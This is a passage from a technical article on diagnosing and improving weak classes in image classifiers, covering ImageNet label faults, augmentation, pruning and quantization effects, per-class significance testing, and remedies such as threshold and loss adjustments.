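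Re-scoring can also overstate accuracy. If every picture of a screen also shows a keyboard, a model that always predicts "keyboard" scores 100% on "screen" without recognising any screens. Volkov and colleagues therefore also tested models on 38,628 cropped regions that each contain exactly one annotated object. The accuracy of EVA-02, the best model on whole images, fell from 91.4% to 77.8%, although the missing background probably caused some of that drop.

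In the 2026 audit, new labels raised the accuracy of multimodal language models by 5 to 6 points, but that of classifiers trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 points, probably because the ImageNet-trained models have learned the quirks of the original labels. A class that is weak in a multimodal model but fine in an ImageNet-trained one may therefore well have faulty labels. Some errors remain even with the new labels. On images with a single correct label that differs from the original one, all ten models in the audit scored only 36% to 46%.

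Corrected labels contain errors too. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared earlier corrections of the validation set. Of the images, 57% had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the set. In the later work on 625 classes, annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels, and adopted or added its answer in about half of these cases. Labels for animal species are especially doubtful, because the annotators in the 2026 audit were not wildlife experts.

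Some dataset faults are obvious only to someone who looks at the images. According to *Flaws of ImageNet*, the "canoe" images in the validation set all show kayaks, while those in the training set mostly show canoes. Recall on "canoe" therefore measures how often a model calls a kayak a canoe. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, so the class's recall depends mostly on whether a model classifies that building correctly.

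### Near-duplicate classes and the case of "screen"

Two classes can overlap so much that no model could separate them reliably. ImageNet has one class for "tabby cat" and another for "tiger cat", meaning a cat with a striped coat. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, labelled 57% of the "tiger cat" training images as tabbies, 24% as tigers and 7% as tiger cats. It was right on 99% of the images in the "tiger" class, so most of that 24% probably are tigers. Collecting more images in the same way would not make the class any clearer.

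The ResNet-50 has 16% accuracy on "screen", whose full ImageNet name is "screen, CRT screen". *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an expert review of ImageNet errors, treats "screen" and "monitor" as the same class. Tsipras and colleagues list the two among ten pairs of classes that even the best models of the time told apart only slightly better than chance.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the labels "screen" and "monitor" overlap, using the ReaL labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which allow several labels per image. Of the images labelled "screen", 87% are also labelled "monitor". Of the images with at least one of the two labels, 37% have both. These figures imply that "monitor" applies to about 2.2 times as many images as "screen", and that only about 39% of the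 images labelled "monitor" are also labelled "screen".

Nearly every screen is therefore a monitor, but screens make up less than half of monitors. This supports accepting "monitor" for an image labelled "screen", but not always accepting "screen" for an image labelled "monitor". The 2026 audit also does not merge the two classes, because not every CRT screen is a monitor. The class "desktop computer" adds to the confusion, since 59% of the screen images also carry that label.

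Cui and colleagues found that scoring with the ReaL labels raised the worst class's accuracy from 16% to 45%. Accuracy on "screen", the class that had scored 16%, must therefore have risen by at least 29 points, which means roughly a third or more of the model's apparent errors on it were acceptable answers. But 45% is still far below the best class's 100%, so the labels don't explain the whole gap.

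### Reading confusions in both directions

Once label faults are removed, the remaining errors need to be sorted by type. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, built a program that does this and ran it on 962 models. It first removes errors due to overlapping classes and missing labels. It then identifies confusions between very similar classes, objects that belong to no ImageNet class, unusual examples of a class, and predictions of an object that often appears alongside the true one but is absent from the image. It counts any other error as a serious failure. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's original errors. Of the errors that remained after re-scoring, confusions between similar classes explained up to 88% for living things and up to 50% for manufactured objects.

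When an error has several possible causes, the program assigns it the mildest one, so it tends to undercount serious failures. A tester without such a program can follow the same order by hand, starting with the weak class's most common confusions.

Comparing how often a model mistakes class A for class B with how often it mistakes B for A can also show whether a loss of recall is real. Research on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, provides an example. A common form, random resized cropping, cuts a random rectangle out of each training image and enlarges it. At the usual setting, the rectangle can cover as little as 8% of the image. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that cropping this strong raises average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers accuracy on some classes by as much as 20%.

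Kirichenko and colleagues checked how much of this loss was real. They trained ten ResNet-50s at each of ten cropping strengths and scored them on both the original and the ReaL labels. On the original labels, strong cropping lowered accuracy on the 50 most affected classes by about 5 points on average. On the ReaL labels, the drop for those classes was only about 1 point. For "barn spider", accuracy on the original labels fell from 63% to 47%, while accuracy on the ReaL labels was highest under the strongest cropping.

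The drop from 5 points to 1 probably overstates the effect of the labels, because the 50 classes were chosen for their large losses on the original labels, which inflates the 5-point figure. It is fairer to count the affected classes separately under each set of labels. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points. With the ReaL labels, 37 did and none lost more than 11, so more than half of the apparent damage went away, but some of it was real.

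Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the main confusions of the most affected classes, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. The last two columns show the percentage-point changes for the example pair under strong cropping.

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example | Increase in first class mistaken for second | Decrease in second mistaken for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct | 53% | Frying pan, wok | 3.4 | 2.6 |
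| Often in the same picture | 21% | Academic gown, mortarboard | 18.4 | 7.0 |
| Practically the same class | 16% | Sunglass, sunglasses | 13.0 | 22.4 |
| Unrelated | 10% | Bath towel, pillow | 4.4 | 0.6 |

With "sunglass" and "sunglasses", one confusion became more common, but the opposite one decreased by even more. The model had mostly switched to a different name for the same object. With bath towels and pillows, the opposite confusion hardly decreased, so nearly all of the added confusions were new mistakes. Recall alone would have made the "sunglass" problem look worse than the "bath towel" one. "Screen" looks more like the "sunglass" case, since strong cropping made the models mistake screens for monitors 3.2 points more often and monitors for screens 6.4 points less often.

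### Why changing the weak class's own training can fail

According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the real losses arise because cropping makes the training images of different classes overlap. For example, a small crop of a car image may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car". The network then learns to label wheels as "car", and recall on the class "wheel" falls. Fixing this therefore means changing the training images of cars, even though "wheel" is the class that looks weak.

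Balestriero and colleagues had tried the opposite. They stopped augmenting the classes that lost accuracy and kept strong augmentation for the rest. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this and compared it with their own method, which finds the classes whose false positives increased most under strong cropping. For each of them, it picks the cropping strength that gives the fewest errors in total, counting both images the model misses and images it wrongly assigns to the class. These are the accuracies on the original labels:

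| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the affected classes, strong for the rest | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for the 50 classes with the most added false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Adjusting the cropping for the classes that were wrongly predicted raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.4 points (rounded to 2.5 in the paper's text) and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing augmentation from the affected classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. In the car example, removing augmentation leaves the misleading car crops in place and takes away the correctly labeled close-ups of wheels, which pushes the network further toward predicting "car" for close-ups.

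The method recovered a little under half of the 5.2 points that mild cropping would have restored. That figure may be too high, because Kirichenko and colleagues used the same validation images to choose the settings and to measure the gain. The method also worked on a small vision transformer, where adjusting only ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. The method has to be used from the start of training. When the researchers applied it in five extra epochs (passes through the training data) at the end of ordinary training, accuracy on the affected classes fell slightly.

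Balestriero and colleagues argued instead that a strong crop can remove whatever identifies the object, and that this happens sooner for some classes than for others. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found support for this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Recall on "sandal" rose until the crops were 36% shorter on each side, peaking at 99.4%, while recall on "coat" began to fall from 86% when crops were 10% shorter and was near zero by the time they were 43% shorter.

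Both explanations fit the coats, since a close crop of a coat loses its outline and also looks like a shirt. But they imply different remedies. If the only problem were that crops of the weak class had lost their content, leaving its images uncropped should have helped. On ImageNet it hurt instead, which is good evidence that overlap with other classes matters more there. The dataset and architecture also matter. Angelakis and Rass found that the losses began at much milder cropping on their small images than on ImageNet, and that a vision transformer was more robust or followed a different pattern.

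### Features or the final layer

If the labels and the augmentation are sound, the fault may lie inside the network. The final layer uses an image's features $h$ to give each class $k$ a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest one:

$$\text{score}_k = w_k\cdot h+b_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k+b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the class's weight vector, $\theta_k$ is the angle between it and the features, and $b_k$ is a constant. A class could be weak because its weight vector is too short or points in nearly the same direction as another class's. Both faults would be in the final layer, which takes little compute to retrain. The class could also be weak because the features of its images overlap with those of other classes, in which case a new final layer would help little.

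Cui and colleagues tested these possibilities on ImageNet:

- They compared the lengths of the weight vectors and found them about equal for easy and hard classes.
- They measured the average angle between each class's weight vector and all the others. Most hard classes were further from the other classes than easy ones were, which is the reverse of what a crowded final layer would produce.
- They bypassed the final layer and labelled each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features. The large gaps between classes remained.
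- They trained networks with a fixed final layer whose weight vectors all had the same length and the same angle to one another. The gaps remained here too.

They concluded that the features are at fault. The last two tests are the most convincing because they exclude the learned final layer. But none of the four tests can distinguish poor features from poor labels. If half of a screen's nearest neighbours are labelled "monitor", the vote will often be wrong however good the features are. This is another reason to check the labels first.

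The results differ when some classes are rare. When Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the common classes had longer weight vectors and higher recall. Retraining only the final layer, with all classes equally represented, made the vectors' lengths more even and raised recall on the rare classes.

When class sizes are uneven, the model mainly mistakes examples for common classes, whereas with equal class sizes it mainly confuses hard classes with each other. This suggests a quick check of why a class is weak, using its precision and recall from the confusion matrix. A rare class that the model seldom predicts tends to have low recall but high precision, like the trucks in the textbook example near the start, while a class with poor features tends to be low in both.

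Cui and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why wrong predictions and low recall go together on balanced data. Add up the network's confidence in class $k$ over all the training images. When training has fully converged, this total equals the number of training images in the class, $n_k$:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{x\in k}p_k(x)}_{\text{images of class }k}+\underbrace{\sum_{x\notin k}p_k(x)}_{\text{images of other classes}}=n_k$$

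The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to a class's score is $p_k(x)-1$ for images of the class and $p_k(x)$ for all others. These gradients have to add up to zero, so the model's total confidence in a class, summed over all images, must equal the number of images in that class, $n_k$. If a class has 1,000 images and the model assigns it a total confidence of 300 on images of other classes, only 700 is left for its own images. When classes are the same size, a class that gets more confidence on other classes' images must get less on its own. A common class can get a lot of this false confidence and still do well, because its $n_k$ is larger.

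The equation shows that false positives and difficulty learning a class go together, but it doesn't establish which one causes the other. Cui and colleagues take it to mean that false positives overwhelm the learning of hard classes, but it would also hold if a class were hard to learn for some other reason and the false positives were a result.

They also found that the features of hard classes vary more from image to image. They think photographs of these classes show more kinds of scene, so the same number of training images includes fewer examples of each kind. This resembles the two-Gaussian model, in which the more spread-out class is the hard one. However, the features come from the trained network, which may scatter a class's images simply because it learned that class badly. One test would be to add more varied training images, which should help more than the same number of images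 of familiar scenes if variety is the cause.

### The pull towards easy classes

A network may also learn easy examples at the expense of hard ones. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Bell and Sagun (2023) asked in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* whether this bias widens the accuracy gap between easy and hard parts of a dataset even when the parts are the same size.

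One experiment used pairs of classes from CIFAR-100. Some pairs were easy to tell apart, such as flowers and aquatic mammals, and others were hard, such as medium-sized mammals and carnivores. Networks first learned each pair separately, which gave an accuracy gap $\tilde d$ between the easy and hard pairs. A network then learned both pairs together, joined into a single two-way task, which gave a new gap $d$. The ratio $k=d/\tilde d$ is above 1 if training on both pairs together widens the gap.

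For a ResNet-18, the ratio was 1.19 ± 0.12, so a gap of 10 points would grow to about 12. For the much older and smaller LeNet, it was 0.84 ± 0.04, but simple models like LeNet had poor accuracy on the whole dataset, which leaves less room for a gap. If the ± figures are standard errors, the ResNet-18 ratio is not clearly different from 1. Even if the true ratio is 1.19, about five sixths of the gap already existed when the network learned the pairs separately. Simplicity bias therefore seems to make an existing weakness somewhat worse and is unlikely to be its main cause.

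The ratio also depended on training choices. It peaked at about 1.2 early in training and settled slightly above 1, so stopping early may leave a wider gap. Widening the network brought the ratio close to 1, and penalizing how sharply the output changes with the input brought it below 1. Changing the weight decay had almost no effect.

A tester can adapt this experiment to a single weak class by training a new model on only that class and the two or three classes it is most often confused with. The tester then scores both models on the same images, ignoring the original model's scores for all other classes, so that both models choose among the same classes. If the new model does much better, competition from the classes left out is probably part of the problem. If it does no better, the cause is more likely to be the images or the labels.

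### What to do about each cause

| What the tester finds | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Many "wrong" answers name another object in the picture | Missing labels | Re-score with several accepted labels |
| Two classes contain the same kinds of image | Near-duplicate classes | Merge them or accept either answer, unless users need the distinction |
| Test images differ in kind from training images | Unrepresentative data | Collect new test images before changing the model |
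| Recall falls under stronger augmentation while another class gains false positives | Overlap created by augmentation | Weaken the augmentation of the class that gains false positives |
| Recall is low, precision is high and the class is rare in training | Final layer favours common classes | Retrain the final layer on balanced data |
| Recall and precision are both low, and a nearest-neighbour vote does no better | Poor features | Try better pretraining or more varied images of the class |
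| A model trained on only the confused classes does much better | Competition from easier classes | Train for longer, or show the weak class more often |

Bell and Sagun tried two remedies for the last cause on a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The network was least accurate for faces that annotators had labelled as black, even though every racial group had the same number of images. Adding about 60% more images of that group narrowed the gap. Showing the network the group's existing images twice as often also helped, but less.

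Several causes can apply to the same class, and the evidence for some of them appears to conflict. Cui and colleagues found that common forms of augmentation helped hard classes more than easy ones, while Kirichenko and colleagues found that augmentation harmed certain classes. Both can be true, because the first result is an average over a third of all classes and the second concerns the 50 classes whose accuracy fell most. A developer who adds augmentation to help one weak class should therefore check whether other classes got worse.

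Researchers also disagree about how much of a class's difficulty comes from the data. Benz and colleagues found that different networks tend to be weak on the same classes, which suggests that the images or labels are the cause. Bell and Sagun compared a wider range of models, from a support vector machine (an older method without layers) to networks pretrained on a billion photographs. The models' rankings of which classes were hard to tell apart always agreed to some extent, but sometimes only weakly. The distance between two classes' average images barely predicted how well models could tell them apart. A diagnosis made on one ResNet is therefore a reasonable guide to another trained on the same images, but developers need to repeat it when they switch to a very different design or different pretraining data.

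## Checking every class when a model is compressed or its data cut

Developers often change a classifier after testing it, usually to make it smaller, faster or cheaper to train. Pruning sets some of the network's weights to zero. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers (int8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Data pruning trains the same network on a selected part of the training set.

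Each time a model is compressed or its data cut, the new version needs its own per-class table. Developers tend to accept such a change if overall accuracy stays about the same, but in the invented road test, overall accuracy rose even though the new version missed every cyclist.

### Pruned and quantized ImageNet models

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning, and 30 without pruning. For each class, they subtracted each model's overall accuracy from its recall on that class. They used Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups, to check whether pruning changed that difference. A class counted as affected if the p-value was 0.05 or less.

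| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights (float16) | 76.65% | 58 |
| int8, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |
| int8, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |

Testing 1,000 classes at a 5% threshold would produce about 50 false alarms even if compression affected every class alike, and Hooker and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. The 58 classes flagged for float16 and the 68 for 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of any effect. The 372 flagged at 70% pruning are stronger evidence, since at most about 50 are likely to be false alarms.

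A significant difference can still be small. If a class's recall varies by 3 points from one training run to the next, 30 runs of each kind are enough to make a difference of about 1.5 points significant, which is less than one image in an ImageNet class of 50. The class also may not have gotten worse, because its change is measured relative to the change in overall accuracy. Overall accuracy fell by about 4 points at 90% pruning, so a class whose recall stayed at 99% would count as having gained 4 points. But Hooker and colleagues report that the average loss among the affected classes was far larger than the average gain, so the damage was concentrated in relatively few classes.

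They also looked for individual images on which the pruned models' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned models. At 90% pruning, the answers differed on about 10% of the test images. In a study with 85 volunteers, 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Some of the apparent damage to a class may therefore be a switch between two acceptable answers, so it's worth re-scoring the affected classes with corrected labels.

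Heavy pruning lowered accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones. At 90% pruning, accuracy under impulse noise (random black and white pixels) fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, four times the drop on clean images.

### Why weak classes tend to lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the uneven damage with a limit on how much pruning can raise a class's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If pruning moves the weights by a distance $\Delta$, the increase $R_a$ for class $a$ satisfies

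$$R_a\;\le\;\lVert g_a\rVert\,\Delta+\tfrac12\,\lambda_a\,\Delta^2+\text{smaller terms}$$

Here $\lVert g_a\rVert$ is the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the class's loss changes with the weights, and $\lambda_a$ is the greatest curvature of that loss. The same change in the weights can harm a class more if its loss is steep or sharply curved.

Rare classes tend to have steep losses. Training settles where the overall loss is flat, so the classes' gradients, weighted by class size, cancel out. If one of two classes has nine times as many examples as the other, the rarer class's gradient must be nine times as large. When the two classes are the same size, their gradients are equally large, so any difference in the limit must come from the curvature of their losses.

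Curvature depends partly on how close the examples are to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. For a two-class model with confidence $p$, closeness enters the formula as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided about an image and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. A class with many borderline images is therefore more exposed to accuracy loss.

Tran and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts photographs of faces into five ethnic categories. Under pruning, accuracy on the largest category, with 42% of the images, held steady or improved, while accuracy on the smallest, with 7%, fell sharply. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, so it can be used to identify classes at risk but not to predict how much accuracy each will lose.

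*Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020) found the same pattern in a much larger collection of 120,906 image classifiers. Pruned models did worse on under-represented classes and on classes with more complex images, even after allowing for each class's accuracy before pruning. In one case study, pruning a digit classifier very heavily lowered its overall accuracy from about 97% to 78%. Three groups of writers lost similar amounts on average, but accuracy on one person's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%, which a table of per-class accuracy would not show.

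### A collapse caused by the pruning recipe

Some damage to individual classes is avoidable. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) pruned a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. Removing 80% of the weights in each layer lowered overall accuracy from 70.8% to 55.2% and materially damaged 17 classes. In one model, recall on one type of attack fell from 68% to zero.

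Testing only whether the network could tell attacks from harmless traffic would not have revealed this, because the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for that task rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972. Meanwhile, the share of harmless traffic that the network flagged as an attack rose from 32% to 82%. These false alarms had little effect on the F1 score because attacks far outnumber harmless traffic in the test set.

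The cause was the first layer, which has only 192 weights. Pruning left 38 of them and disconnected almost half of the layer's filters from the input. When Biswas left this layer whole and pruned the others as before, pruning damaged only two classes. Using one size threshold for all the network's weights, instead of removing the same share from each layer, damaged none. Developers who find that pruning has ruined accuracy on a class should try another pruning method before concluding that the smaller network lacks the capacity.

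Biswas also used a stricter definition of damage than a significance test. A class counted as damaged only if its recall fell by at least 10 points, and by more than twice its normal variation between training runs, in at least three of five runs. This rule excludes the small but statistically significant shifts that inflate counts like those for ImageNet.

Although some studies find that pruning hurts certain classes more than others, *Deep Learning-Driven Peptide Classification in Biological Nanopores* (2025) concluded that the damage did not depend on the class. Its evidence was that overall (micro) and balanced (macro) accuracy fell together. Both are averages, so they could fall together even if accuracy on a few classes had collapsed.

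### Recent evidence on quantization and distillation

The effect of quantization varies widely, even between methods called "int8". Biswas found that int8 left the traffic classifier's results unchanged. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) reports that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.0% to 66.5%, but lowered two other networks' accuracy by only one or two points. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found that one standard int8 method changed 30% of the decisions made by a text model that chooses between named options. Nearly all the changes came from one type of layer, and keeping layers of that type at full precision reduced the figure to 2.9%.

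Khan and Tiwari also found that test data similar to the model's training data understated the problem. Rounding the weights to 4 bits in small groups changed 4.3% of decisions on such data, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. They counted how often the compressed model's answers differed from the original's, which doesn't require labels. A tester can do the same with unlabelled images from actual use and tally the changes by the class that the original model predicted.

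*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) shows that quantization cannot change a model's top answer if that answer's score leads the runner-up's by more than twice the largest rounding error. Rounding can at worst lower the first score by that error and raise the second by the same amount. Most inputs in the paper's classification tests had a wide enough lead. Before quantizing, a tester could calculate the share of each class's images with a narrow lead, which would show which classes are most at risk.

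Switching to a smaller network can lower balanced accuracy more than the quantization that follows. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) replaced a classifier of 120 plant-health conditions with a smaller network, then converted it to int8 for use on phones. Overall accuracy went from 98.51% to 98.46% over the whole process. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.48 points, 0.44 of them from the switch. Checking each step separately, as they did, shows which one to undo. Average recall on classes with "fruit" in their name fell from 85.9% to 79.0%, though the true drop may be smaller because Ahmed and Abbas picked out these classes while examining the errors.

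Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, applied a test like Hooker and colleagues' to distilled models. They varied the temperature, a setting that spreads the teacher's confidence over more classes as it rises, so the student learns more about which classes the teacher finds similar. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and counted the classes on which the student differed significantly from each of two other models:

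| Temperature | Student's overall accuracy | Classes that differ from the teacher | Classes that differ from the same small network trained without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9% | 314 | 77 |
| 10 | 70.8% | 86 | 408 |

At the higher temperature, the student's strong and weak classes matched the teacher's more closely. This is welcome only if users can tolerate poor accuracy on the teacher's weak classes. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained only five models of each kind and used a 5% threshold, so the counts of 77 and 86 are not far above what chance would produce.

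Quantization can also affect language models unevenly. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantized models were more likely to make prediction errors on a specific group of people in one benchmark. In another benchmark, the effect was below 2% when measured from the models' probabilities. These results concern groups of people, so they don't show how quantization affects individual classes.

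### Selecting the training data

Data-pruning methods usually train a preliminary model, score each training example by how useful it seems, and discard the lowest-scoring ones. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several such methods. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples on which the preliminary model's confidence in the right answer varies most during training. It arguably had the best average accuracy for one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but it did very badly on the worst class. When it kept only 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely. It also tended to cut most from the classes that already had low accuracy.

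The method that Vysogorets and colleagues propose, DRoP, keeps more examples of the classes on which the preliminary model makes more errors. If $d$ is the share of the whole training set to keep and $r_k$ is the preliminary model's recall on class $k$, the share of that class to keep is

$$d_k=d\times\frac{1-r_k}{\text{average of }(1-r)\text{ over all examples}}$$

Suppose two classes of equal size have recalls of 90% and 60%, and the developer wants to keep half of the data. The average error is 25%, so DRoP keeps 20% of the easy class and 80% of the hard one. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the other classes. It picks examples at random within each class.

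When Vysogorets and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-100 in this way, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. They explain the gain with two bell curves, much like the model of adversarial training described earlier, with the hard class twice as spread out as the easy one. With equal numbers of examples, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 12.1% of the hard class and 4.8% of the easy one. With twice as many hard examples as easy ones, the best threshold shifts and misclassifies 9.1% of each class.

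However, DRoP doesn't account for why a class is weak. If a class has low recall because its label duplicates another's, as with "screen" and "monitor", DRoP will keep more of its images and fewer from classes that could have benefited from more data.

### Comparing two versions on the same images

A tester can compare an old and a new version of a classifier as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the list of classes and the largest acceptable drop in recall for each.
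2. Run both versions on the same images, using the exact file that users will receive.
3. For each class, count the images that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and apply the paired test below.
4. Repeat the test for false predictions, by counting the images of other classes that only the new version, or only the old one, assigns to the class.
5. Report each change in recall with a confidence interval.
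6. Repeat the comparison on corrupted or unfamiliar images.

Suppose the old version gets 450 of a class's 500 images right. The new version gets 40 of those 450 wrong but 15 of the other 50 right, so recall falls from 90% to 85%. The 40 images are negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of examples the old version got right, which here is 40/450, or 8.9%.

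McNemar's test uses only the images that changed between right and wrong. If $b$ is the number that became wrong and $c$ the number that became right, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(40-15)^2}{40+15}=11.4$$

If neither version were better on this class, each of the 55 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The observed value of 11.4 has a p-value of about 0.0008, which is below the Bonferroni threshold for 20 classes (0.05 / 20 = 0.0025), so the drop remains significant. A test that treated the two recalls as if they came from separate sets of 500 images would give a p-value of about 0.017, which is not significant after correction. The 95% interval for the change in recall runs from a loss of 7.9 points to a loss of 2.1. If the largest acceptable drop was 3 points, the new version has not been shown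 to stay within that limit.

When few images change between right and wrong, the tester should use the exact version of the test, which treats each change as a fair coin toss. This version has little power in small classes. With a correction for 1,000 classes, the result is significant only if at least 16 images become wrong, even when none become right. In an ImageNet class of 50 images, that is a drop of 32 points, so a class can lose a quarter of its recall without a significant result. The tester can collect more images of the classes with the largest drops and retest those classes on the new images.

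McNemar's test, like overall accuracy, can miss a drop in one class when it is applied to the whole test set. In *CropCop*, only the original model was right on 105 images and only the final model on 97. This gives a p-value of 0.62, which is not a significant difference, even though the final model did worse on fruit.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) argues that negative flips are especially likely when an update adds new classes, because fitting more classes into the same space shrinks the margins between them. The old classes therefore need retesting even if their training images haven't changed.

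A paired test compares only two models, so the differences it finds may come from retraining rather than compression. Developers can check this by retraining the original model with a new random seed and counting how many images in each class have different results. To judge a compression method, they need several pairs of models. Biswas's five networks were all pruned with the same recipe, but their average F1 scores across classes ranged from 0.009 to 0.405 afterward.

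## Improving weak classes and what it costs

Once testers know why a class is weak, developers can choose a remedy. The options range from adding a constant to one class's score, which takes minutes, to collecting thousands of new images. Most remedies shift some errors from the weak class to other classes, so developers need to measure recall for every class again afterwards.

### Adjusting decision thresholds

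The smallest change adds a constant to a class's score before the model picks the highest one, without changing the network. A common choice for rare classes is logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's score. This has the same effect as dividing the model's confidence in each class by that share. Suppose a model trained on the class mix of the invented road test is 90% confident that an image shows a car, 7% a pedestrian and 3% a cyclist. Dividing by shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 gives 1.0, 0.9 and 1.5, so the label changes from "car" to "cyclist".

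Zhu and colleagues tested logit adjustment on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Average recall on the hardest third of the classes rose from 5.4% to 15.6%, while recall on the easiest third fell from 69.6% to 66.9%. The method has no effect on balanced data, because every class has the same share of the training images.

Developers can still search for a good constant for each class on held-out images, but this will mostly reduce errors in some classes by increasing them in others. In the one-feature example used earlier to explain adversarial training, moving the threshold until both classes have the same error rate raises the average error from 8.5% to 9.1%.

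Threshold changes suit a class with low recall and high precision, since the model can predict it more often before precision falls too low. Cyclists in the road test have 40% recall but only 50% precision. If a lower threshold correctly identified 60 more cyclists but also mislabelled 180 previously correct cars as cyclists, recall would rise to 70%, precision would fall to 35%, and overall accuracy would drop from 96.2% to 95.0%.

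### Retraining the final layer

Retraining the final layer on balanced data, with the features frozen, also suits rare classes. It can do more than adjusting a threshold because it changes the direction of each class's weight vector as well as the bias term. It should do little for classes that are weak even when the data is balanced, since Cui and colleagues traced that weakness to the features.

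Zhu and colleagues found roughly the same thing. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, froze it, and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. When they replaced the usual loss function with their own, described below, average recall rose from 50.7% to 52.7% on the hard third of classes and from 89.0% to 89.6% on the easy third. The better final layer therefore narrowed the gap between the two thirds from 38.3 to 36.9 points.

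### Reweighting classes

A developer can also multiply each training image's loss by a weight for its class, so that mistakes on the weak class count more. This makes sense when easier or more common classes dominate training. But a large network can often fit nearly all its training images, including those of the weak class. Its errors then appear mainly on new images, and multiplying a training loss that is already close to zero changes little.

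Giving more weight to individual examples that a model gets wrong can lower recall on weak classes. Zhu and colleagues tried two such methods on ImageNet, and average recall on the hard third of classes fell from 56.4% to 55.2% with LfF and 55.7% with JTT. This may be because some of those examples have wrong labels, which the network then learns more thoroughly.

The most extreme form of reweighting minimises the loss of whichever class is currently worst. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that this made training oscillate. All the weight went to one class, the others got worse, and the weight then moved to the new worst class. Their method, CLAM, avoids this by capping the ratio between the largest and smallest class weights. Compared with ordinary training, it raised average accuracy on the worst tenth of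 the classes on all five datasets in that comparison, though the gains were small, ranging from 0.8 points on ImageNet to 2.8 points on CIFAR-100.

CLAM sets its weights from accuracy on the training images. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use held-out images, but found that this could lower test accuracy, perhaps because it left fewer images for training. A developer with a very small weak class faces the same choice between holding images out and training on them.

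### Larger margins for scattered classes

The margin of a prediction is the true class's score minus the highest other score. Zhu and colleagues' method, MR², demands larger margins from classes whose features vary more, because hard classes tend to have more varied features. For an image of class $y$ with class scores $z_k$, its main loss is

$$\ln\Big[1+\sum_{k\neq y}\exp\Big(\frac{z_k-z_y}{\gamma_y}\Big)\Big]$$

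With $\gamma_y=1$ this is the usual training loss. Suppose there is only one other class and the true class leads by 2. The loss is 0.13 with $\gamma_y=1$ and 0.31 with $\gamma_y=2$. The lead has to double to 4 to bring the loss back to 0.13.

The method recalculates each class's margin setting during training:

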